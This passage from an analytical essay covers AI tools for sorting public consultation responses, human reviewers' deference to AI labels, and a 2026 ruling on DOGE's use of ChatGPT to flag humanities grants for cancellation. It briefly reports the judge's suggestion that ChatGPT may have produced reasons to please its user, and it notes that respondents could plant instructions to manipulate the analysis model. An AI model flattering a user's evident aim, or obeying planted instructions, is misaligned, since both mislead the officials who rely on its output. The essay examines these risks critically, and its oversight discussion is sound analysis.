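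The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult with far less checking. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then "only needed 22 hours to check the results".

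Twenty-two hours divided among 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, enough to read six or seven words, so nobody could have checked every response in that time. According to the Independent Water Commission's summary of responses (2025), an evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample.

The published summary doesn't give the sample size, but the time spent allows a rough estimate. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per check, 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 checks, or 1,700 responses if two people checked each one. The call for evidence had 73 questions, and a person could answer many of them. An interim summary by the Independent Water Commission (2025) reports 14,756 answers to one open question, about who should set priorities for the water system. At that rate, the experts could have checked less than a quarter of those answers, even if they had checked nothing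 else.

The figure of 50,000 responses is also misleading, because only 1,769 came directly through the official website, email or post. The other 48,345, or 96%, came through four campaigns, one of which used a single template. The Commission reported on that campaign and one other separately because their responses didn't follow the questionnaire. Policy experts also individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, so the 22 hours were only part of the human effort.

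This division of labour is defensible, since a regulator's 40-page submission contains more to weigh than a campaign form. But it means that people read the organisations' responses, while a machine labelled the responses of most members of the public, and a person may or may not have checked those labels. The press release would have been more useful if it had stated how many answers the experts checked and how they chose them.

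### Why 83% and 55% are not comparable

According to the same press release, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The Incubator for AI's *Insights*, a page that summarises its evaluations, has the figures for a fairer comparison. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. If those are the results for the two groups, the pairs compare as follows:

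| Pair | Identical labels |
|---|---|
| Consult and one group | 64% |
| Consult and the other group | 69% |
| The two groups | 55% |

The advantage shrinks from 28 percentage points to between 9 and 14. In the published figures, Consult matched one group on 64% of responses, the other on 69%, and at least one of them on 83%, so it must have matched both on 50% (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55%, nearly always because both had left Consult's labels unchanged. Both groups rejected its labels and chose the same alternative on only about 5% of responses.

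Consult would still score higher if each group also had two chances to match. One group matched either Consult or the other group on about 69% of responses, and the second group did so on about 74%, compared with 83% for Consult. But these figures have the same problem as the work and pensions evaluation, because both groups started from Consult's labels.

### CAT with and without its labels in view

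The Department for Transport tested CAT in both ways. In the blind tests, people labelled responses without seeing CAT's labels. In the live pilots, social researchers saw the labels and changed any they disagreed with.

| | Blind | Labels in view |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| People doing the labelling | Mostly paid online workers | Social researchers |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
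| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference is in precision. On average, people who worked without seeing CAT's labels didn't choose 29% of the labels it chose, but people who could see them removed only about 4%. Reviewers who deferred to CAT would produce this pattern. An unnecessary label does no obvious harm, and removing it means deciding that CAT is wrong. Consult's reviewers also added labels more than twice as often as they removed them.

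But the same pattern can have an innocent explanation. Reviewers working with a list of 20 themes can easily forget one, and seeing its label on the screen can remind them. If "accessibility" is already ticked, they may look at the response again, find a remark about ramps, and rightly keep the label. In that case the corrected labels are better than the blind ones, which missed a theme.

The tests also used different people, questions and lists of themes, and CAT's model improved along the way. The department's own researchers labelled the responses to three of the 11 blind questions, and CAT's average F1 on these was 0.82. Comparing only these three with the live pilots reduces the gap from 0.18 to 0.11. Deference could explain some or all of the remaining gap, but three questions are too few to tell.

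A more revealing result in the evaluation's annex involves no AI. To prepare the blind tests, two researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. To save time on the next two questions, each researcher labelled one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Agreement rose to 0.99, probably because the reviewers could see their colleague's labels, although the questions differed and each review covered only 20 of 200 responses. People who check finished labels agree with them much more often than people who start from scratch, whoever made the labels.

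Comparisons of CAT with single human labellers show a similar pattern. On the question where agreement between the researchers was 0.77, agreement between CAT and a researcher who hadn't seen its labels was only 0.60. On a question from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, agreement was 0.75 between two people, but 0.92 between CAT and a person who had corrected its labels. Each comparison covers only 50 responses. Agreement between CAT and the paid online workers, who all worked blind, was slightly higher than agreement among the workers themselves.

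CAT is probably about as consistent as a paid online worker and may be less consistent than a trained researcher. The score of 0.93 shows that researchers found its labels acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same labels themselves. A department could test this by giving the same researchers some responses with CAT's labels, some with none, and some with a few deliberately wrong labels.

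### More decisions, fewer errors, more harm

In the previous section's example, the housing office sent out 20 wrong decisions because 5% of its 1,000 drafts contained a serious error and officials missed 40% of these. The same calculation applies to any work that people check:

Errors let through = volume × error rate × share missed by reviewers

Suppose a better AI system halves the error rate, and the office responds by handling three times as many cases. If officials still miss 40% of the errors, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 30 (3 × ½ = 1.5), and errors harm 50% more people.

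In practice, the share missed would probably rise too. Officials with three times as many drafts and the same working hours must read faster or skip some. The last column of the table shows the result if they check 1,000 of the 3,000 drafts as carefully as before and approve the rest unread.

| | Before | Three times the volume, same care | Three times the volume, same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
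| Error rate | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Errors in the drafts | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Share missed | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Errors let through | 20 | 30 | 60 |

To get back to 20 missed errors out of 75, officials would have to miss no more than 27%, so they would need to catch a larger share of errors while handling three times as many drafts. The office would do better to decide how many drafts its officials can check properly and limit the volume to that, or hire more people with some of the money it saves. The extra volume may still be worth having. If 2,000 more families get a prompt decision on their rent, 10 or even 40 more errors could be acceptable, especially if applicants can appeal easily, but somebody ought to make that choice openly.

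The volume of text in consultations could also grow. A department that can analyse 50,000 responses for £240 has less reason to limit the number of open questions it asks, and anyone can use a chatbot to write a long reply to each one.

The formula assumes that errors are equally important and independent, which isn't true in a consultation. Most wrong labels shift a count by one, but a label that hides a fatal flaw in the proposal could matter more than all the others together. Errors also tend to repeat. On one question in the Scottish trial, reviewers removed 148 labels, 84 of them for the same theme. Six people would each mislabel responses differently, so some of their errors would cancel out. A single model can mislabel every similar response in the same way, which biases the count but also makes the error easier to find.

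### Sampling, risk-based review and reading everything

Suppose a question receives 10,000 answers. An office could check all of them, a random sample, or those most likely to contain an important error. The times below use the Scottish median of 23 seconds per answer.

| Method | Answers checked | Time | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 | 2.6 hours | Estimating how often the labels are wrong | Leaves errors in the other 9,600 answers |
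| Risk-based review | 1,500, for example | 9.6 hours | Correcting errors that somebody expected | Misses errors that nobody expected |
| Everything | 10,000 | 64 hours | Giving every answer a human reader | Attention may fade long before the end |

Checking a random sample of 400 answers gives a fairly good estimate of the error rate. If reviewers would change 27% of all answers, as in the work and pensions evaluation, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of that. But sampling is a poor way to find rare points. If five people among the 10,000 noticed the same flaw in the proposal, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including any of them.

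CAT's method for choosing how many responses to read when approving themes has the same limit. It assumes that each main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. For 15 such themes and 5,000 responses, it gives a sample of 120 for 95% confidence that every theme appears at least once. That sample is large enough, because the chance of missing one 5% theme is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%, and the chance of missing any of the 15 is about 3%. But a point that only 0.5% of people made would be absent from the sample more than half the time. To find those points, officials depend on the model's list of golden insights, and on reading further if the sample keeps producing new themes.

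The margins of error that CAT reports can make its counts look more accurate than they are. They show how much a count might vary with a different set of respondents, but not how much it might change if labelling errors were corrected. In one consultation on driving tests, questions averaged about 25,600 responses. For a theme in 10% of those, the margin would run from about 9.6% to 10.4%. Yet in the Scottish trial, reviewers' corrections raised the count for one theme by 30%, which would turn 10% into 13%. Checking the labels on a random sample of responses would give a margin that accounts for these errors too.

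In risk-based review, people spend their time where an error is likely or would matter. Going by the Scottish figures, reviewers could have read all 1,086 responses labelled "No reason given" in about seven hours and corrected every case where someone had given a reason. They could also have reread the 318 answers with the theme that accounted for most of the removals. That would have taken about two hours and corrected more than half of the wrongly added labels on that question. It would not have found missing labels, because those are on answers without that theme.

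The model's confidence was not useful for choosing risky answers in CAT, because its internal probabilities were close to certainty for every label the team tested, including those that people judged wrong. The department suggests looking at disagreement between the model runs that vote on each label. That seems more promising, though runs of similar models may misread a response in the same way and agree on the wrong label. Someone could also try to manipulate the analysis by writing a response that contains instructions to the model, and the department is testing CAT against such attacks.

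Reading every response is the right choice for a small consultation. Officials using CAT read all the responses when there were fewer than about 50, and still reported saving time. In a large consultation, reading everything takes a lot of work, and the earlier evidence on automation bias and habituation gives reason to doubt that later responses get as much attention as earlier ones. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response once they had more confidence in the labels.

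Combining the methods would be sensible for a large consultation. Officials would first check a random sample to learn how often the labels are wrong and which themes are prone to errors. They would then review those themes, the responses labelled as giving no reason, and all responses from the people the proposal would affect most. The audit trail should record how many answers people checked in each group, so that nobody has to estimate the amount of checking later by dividing 22 hours by 50,000.

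### More time for judgement, or less contact with the public

Supporters of these tools argue that sorting responses is not the part of the job that needs judgement. An official who spends three months categorising comments has little time or energy left to think about them. Scottish officials told Makinson and colleagues that Consult let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy, and one said it had "saved us a heck of a lot of time". The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation and had saved about 15,000 hours by 2025.

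That estimate assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response carefully. For very large consultations, they often analyse only a sample, so the real saving is probably smaller, but the tools have the advantage of processing every response. They also apply the same list of themes throughout, which the Scottish officials thought reduced the influence of their own expectations.

The public seems fairly comfortable with the idea. Nesta, a British charity that promotes innovation, asked 144 members of the public about Consult in 18 discussion sessions. The Incubator reports strong support, partly because participants understood that the tool would assist human judgement rather than replace it. Their support therefore depends partly on whether officials use the time saved for judgement.

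The case against saving this effort is that officials get to know what people wrote by sorting it. Someone who has read 500 accounts of losing a benefit knows things that a chart of themes can't convey, such as which fears come up together, which objections are well argued, and what the proposal's designers did not foresee. The chart is also a doubtful guide to public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. For this reason, the Department for Transport, in its guidance, prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The Water Commission nevertheless reported that 19% of those who explained their answer to one question mentioned nationalisation. A minister can know that figure without knowing any argument for or against nationalisation, and it is hard to see how knowing the figure alone could count as taking the responses conscientiously into account.

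In a smaller exercise, officials used Consult's underlying software on 800 responses about digital inclusion. They found the main themes faster but still had to read all the responses to write the report. If that is typical, the tools save less time than the labelling figures imply, and officials lose less contact with the public.

Officials working on a consultation about the railways used CAT more cautiously. They analysed the responses by hand and then compared their themes with CAT's to see whether they had missed any. Officials still read every response this way, so it saves almost no time. A quicker version would be for the officials who will advise the minister to read 120 random responses and write down what they notice before they open the AI's list. Users of CAT took about 96 seconds per response when they reviewed themes, so this would take each official a little over three hours.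 The department would then have a dated record of what its officials noticed without the AI's help.

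## How records are used to hold decision makers to account

A dated record of what officials noticed is of little use to the public until someone with the power to act reads it. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York examined the records of one AI-assisted workflow in unusual detail and ruled that the people running it had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants for research, writing and education.

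### The humanities grants case

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Expert panels and staff assess each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chairperson decides. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how the agency cancelled grants that had already passed through this process. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of earlier cancellations.

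In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and certain other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 by how closely it related to those subjects. On 12 March, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the president had created to cut spending. Fox and Cavanaugh had no experience of government or of judging humanities projects.

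1. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".
2. He turned to grants that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to the forbidden subjects. He gave ChatGPT their short descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and explain itself in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.
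3. He copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings to make lists of grants to cancel.
4. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received the lists but didn't know that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.
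5. Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April, over McDonald's name. According to McDonald's testimony, someone else had typed the signature, presumably at DOGE.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the grant applications, and they could hardly have read them in the time they had. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries. Two people each reading one application an hour would need about 18 working weeks to finish, but DOGE sent the letters three weeks after the first meeting.

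ChatGPT's answers were limited to 120 characters, or about twenty words. It linked DEI to a new edition of the laws of ancient Rome, recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It found no link to DEI in a series in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because that series "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT answered "no" for West Texas, so it didn't agree to everything. The wording of the question may explain much of the result, since it asked whether a project related to diversity "at all", and almost any project about people does.

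DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants that it or the agency's staff had marked as DEI. It cancelled the rest because the previous administration had awarded them, and spared only about 40 of that administration's grants.

### What the working files revealed

The termination letter quoted in the ruling mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and did not comply with their terms, although nobody had checked individual grantees' compliance. A grantee who had only the letter could not have worked out how DOGE chose which grants to terminate.

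The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them explained who had selected the grants or how. In December 2025 the court ordered the government to add the missing material, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned the people involved under oath.

| Evidence | What the court learned from it |
|---|---|
| Fox's keyword spreadsheet | He had looked for grants about particular groups of people before he met the agency's leaders |
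| The sheet of ChatGPT's answers | The question, the short descriptions and the reason given for each grant |
| The later lists | Fox had copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word |
| McDonald's email of 1 April | The acting chairman had objected, and believed that the decision was DOGE's |
| Testimony | Nobody had read the applications, and DOGE had written and sent the letters |

The last row matters because a spreadsheet alone could not have proved that nobody read the applications, since Fox and Cavanaugh might have studied every one and left no notes. The intermediate artefacts let the lawyers ask specific questions, and the testimony supplied evidence that the files lacked.

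Neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. Many of these reasons made no sense, so they worked rather like errors planted to test reviewers. Anyone who carefully read the one about the Boston Pops would have questioned it.

The evidence survived because Fox worked in spreadsheets and emailed them, not because anyone had set out to create an audit trail. The app Signal had automatically deleted other messages. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused because they had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to keep them from the court. Without the spreadsheets, the loss could have mattered much more.

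### What the court decided

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She held that once the government acts on such output, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An office therefore remains responsible for an unconstitutional criterion even when a model applies it.

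She ruled against the government on three grounds:

- It had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by cancelling grants for the views they seemed to express or for their association with the previous administration.
- It had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.
- DOGE had no legal authority to terminate the agency's grants at all.

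None of these grounds depends on the use of AI or on how little anyone deliberated. If Fox had spent an hour on each application and then cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, he would still have violated the Constitution. If the chairperson had instead used ChatGPT just as carelessly to apply a lawful test, such as whether grantees had filed their financial reports, all three grounds would probably not apply, and grantees would have to argue that the process itself was arbitrary. Some of the plaintiffs made that argument, but McMahon did not decide it, partly because recent Supreme Court orders have made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants.

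The ruling gives only weak legal support to the idea that officials must read the material an AI system summarises for them, because the court's criticism of the process mattered mainly as evidence of which criterion DOGE had applied and who had really made the decision.

Using records to hold officials to account may also teach them to be more discreet. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that open evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. A more cautious official could tell the model to find fault with each project's budget or methods, and the spreadsheet of answers would then list a respectable reason for every project. Only the instruction would show that the official had asked for those faults, so an office should keep the instructions as well as the answers.

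McMahon issued the ruling on 7 May 2026 and permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government has appealed, but the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) says it must comply in the meantime and has urged grantees to file for reinstatement by 13 July. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). A higher court could still overturn the ruling, but the facts about how DOGE chose which grants to terminate are largely undisputed.

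### AI in American rulemaking

McMahon left open whether a careless process is unlawful in itself. That question arises more often when agencies write regulations. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious".

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem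 and give a satisfactory explanation. Judges may not overturn a rule just because they would have chosen a different one.

Suppose a transport agency proposes a rule on lorry brakes and receives 40,000 comments. An AI system summarises them in ten pages and drafts the final rule with a long explanation. An official reads the summary and the draft, changes a few sentences and signs. The explanation is clear, cites real studies and answers every objection in the summary.

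One position is that an agency's stated reasons and the public comments should satisfy a court, even if the agency used AI to prepare the rule. Judges review the reasons an agency gives and have never asked who wrote them. Junior staff and contractors have long drafted rules for officials who read only part of the file. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. If an engineer commented that the brakes fail in cold weather and the AI summary left this out, the engineer can show the court the comment and that the agency did not respond to it. Opponents of a rule would also use any duty to disclose AI use to demand every prompt, which could delay good rules for years.

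The opposing position is that a court must be able to see how the AI system shaped the rule. Courts have long required agencies to defend the reasons they actually relied on. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. A language model makes contrived explanations very easy to write, so a hundred pages of reasons no longer suggest that staff worked through the problem.

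Some failures are also invisible in the finished text. If the model considered only three kinds of brake and the official never thought of a fourth, the explanation may still read well. Nobody can point to the missing alternative the way the engineer can point to an ignored comment. The instructions to the model might show that someone had asked it to defend a decision already made.

The disagreement depends largely on the purpose of giving reasons. If the purpose is to ensure that rules are sound, judges can learn most of what they need from the final text and the public comments. If it is also to ensure that an accountable person weighed the matter, judges need evidence of the process, because AI can now produce a sound explanation even if no such person did.

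The second view is more convincing for material that officials read in place of the originals. McMahon describes the record that courts review as everything the decision makers considered "directly or indirectly". A ten-page summary that stood in for 40,000 comments seems to fit that description, as do the instructions that determined what went into it. The case for disclosure is weaker when an official only asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. Her ruling doesn't settle either question for rulemaking.

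Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, proposes limiting how agencies use language models instead of regulating disclosure. Under this proposal, agencies should use the models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the output. By that standard, an agency could use a model to look for weaknesses in a draft rule, because an official can judge each one. The summary of 40,000 comments would pass only if officials had a practical way to check it, such as reading a random sample of the comments and searching for points the summary had missed. The agency could put the results in the record.

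### The privilege for internal deliberation

Even if a court wants to see how officials used an AI system, the government may be entitled to withhold the evidence. In American law, the deliberative process privilege protects documents that officials produced as part of reaching a decision, such as a memo arguing against a proposed rule. The privilege exists so that officials can give frank advice without worrying that it will appear in court or in a newspaper. The effect of published transcripts on the Federal Reserve's meetings suggests that this worry is realistic.

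The privilege generally doesn't cover purely factual material, and a document can lose protection if the agency adopts it as the explanation for its decision. A judge can also override the privilege when the need for evidence is strong enough, for example when there are signs of misconduct. But the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents are not normally part of the record, so an agency doesn't have to list the ones it leaves out. A challenger may therefore never learn that an AI summary existed.

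The documents that would best show that officials weighed a decision are the ones the law most readily protects from disclosure. An agency can therefore withhold proof that it deliberated carefully, and it may also be able to withhold signs that it hardly deliberated.

Courts will have to decide how the privilege applies to conversations with an AI system. When an official types "what is the strongest argument against this rule?", it is much like asking a colleague, so the reason for the privilege applies. That reason doesn't extend to the model's reply, because a model doesn't need protection to be frank. But replies often reveal the questions. Someone who reads "The weakest part of your case is the cost estimate" learns what the official was worried about.

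A workable rule might protect exploratory conversations but require the agency to disclose any output it relied on, with the instructions that produced it. ChatGPT's reasons in the grants case would be subject to disclosure because DOGE copied them into its lists. The agency would still have to keep the protected conversations so that a judge could inspect them privately if someone disputed whether they qualified for protection.

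### The EU AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, regulating some records before any dispute arises. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A system that drafts refusals of rent grants would probably count as high-risk. The supplier of a system that only summarises files might argue that the system performs a "preparatory task", which the Act can exempt unless the system profiles people.

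The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, the software supplier is the provider and the housing office is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, and disregarding or overriding its output |
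| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception |

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An office should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

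The duties are useful but leave out much of what a tribunal would want to know about a rent grant. Article 12 concerns events in the system, so a log could comply by recording when the software read the file and produced a draft, without recording the official's reasons. The log must also name the people who verified a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Article 14 requires a design that lets the official override a draft, but the official might never use that power.

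Six months is also short. In the grants case, the court ordered the government to complete the record more than eight months after the terminations. The plaintiffs had sued within about a month, and American law requires parties to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. An applicant who discovers only after two years that the system had ignored a doctor's letter would not have that protection. Six months is a minimum, so the housing office could keep its logs for as long as applicants can appeal or complain. The storage would cost little, but the office would have to protect the personal data for longer.

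### When the supplier has the evidence

The housing office has to answer to the tribunal, but the supplier may have most of the evidence. If the tribunal asks why the summary omitted the doctor's letter, the office has the summary and the official's approval, while the supplier has the hidden instructions on what the model should include, its test results, and perhaps the only log showing whether the software ever opened the letter.

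The AI Act doesn't fully close this gap. Articles 19 and 26 require whoever controls the logs to keep them, so if everything runs on the supplier's computers, the office may have very little to keep. The supplier must give regulators access to its logs on a reasoned request, but the Act gives the applicant no matching right to see them. Under Article 86, many people affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. The office would then owe the applicant an explanation it might be unable to give without the supplier's help.

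In the DOGE case, the court avoided part of this problem because Fox happened to have pasted ChatGPT's answers into his own spreadsheet, so it didn't need OpenAI's copies. But the spreadsheet can't show how the model reached those answers. Asking the same question again would be a poor test, because OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT, and even an ordinary update can erase evidence that depends on a supplier's product.

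Contracts can close more of the gap than the law does. Before buying the system, the housing office could require the supplier to:

- send a copy of each case's log to the office when the case closes
- announce every change to the model or its instructions, and keep the old versions available for testing until the time for appeals has passed
- answer a tribunal's questions by a fixed deadline, with a payment to the office if it fails
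- hand over the logs if it goes out of business

The supplier will probably charge more for this, and may refuse to disclose its instructions to anyone but an independent expert. A small council buying a standard product has little power to insist. Several councils could negotiate together, or a national government could put the terms in a standard contract. Either way, someone would need to check that the logs arrive.

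Even a good contract mainly helps the office find out what the supplier did. It doesn't give the applicant anyone to complain to. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that redress is among the parts of accountability that researchers neglect most.

### What a record can't do by itself

A record tends to protect the organisation more than the person affected if no forum of the kind Bovens describes ever reads it. The organisation designs the record, holds it, and decides when to mention it. If a newspaper asks about a wrongly refused rent grant, the housing office can reply that a trained official reviewed the case and approved the decision at 10:31:20. The applicant may not know that the log exists, let alone that the official had opened the draft only twenty seconds earlier.

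The record can also protect managers at the expense of their staff. It shows the official's name next to the approval, but it may not mention the target of sixty files a day or the decision to buy a system that drops medical letters. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A detailed log of the official's clicks makes it easier to blame the official in this way.

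The grants case shows how much a forum adds. When the government could choose what to produce, it gave the court 27 documents. The rest came out because a judge could order the government to produce more, and because the plaintiffs included national associations that could sustain a lawsuit for a year. A person refused a few hundred pounds of rent support does not have those resources. Even with a powerful forum, the remedy came late. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, said in the complaint that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her university job for a $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before the year was due to begin, and the court ruled a week after the year would have ended.

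The reply to this criticism is that a forum often cannot do anything without a record. Officials created the spreadsheets in March 2025, when no court was involved. If they had discarded them, the judge would have had much less to work with, whatever her powers. A new ombudsman, a parliamentary inquiry or a journalist can also use old records that nobody wanted to read at the time. An official who thinks somebody might read the log one day may take more care, though the experiments on accountability suggest that this effect is unreliable.

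Records can also help people who never complain. The plaintiffs asked the court to treat the grantees as one class, with a subclass for everyone whose grant DOGE had marked as DEI. McMahon found a class action appropriate because the same process had affected all of them. The spreadsheets show who belongs in the subclass. In the housing office, a log showing which files had lost a medical letter would let a tribunal order the office to reopen all of those cases, even for people who had accepted their refusal.

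The reply is right that records are necessary, but it doesn't address the complaint about who benefits from them in the meantime. The housing office could reduce that imbalance by telling each applicant in the refusal letter that an AI system drafted the decision, listing the documents the official opened, and explaining how to get the full record. It could also send that record to the tribunal automatically with every appeal, so that applicants don't have to know what to ask for. If 60 people appeal in a year and each file takes half an hour to check for other people's personal data, the checks would take the office 30 hours a year.
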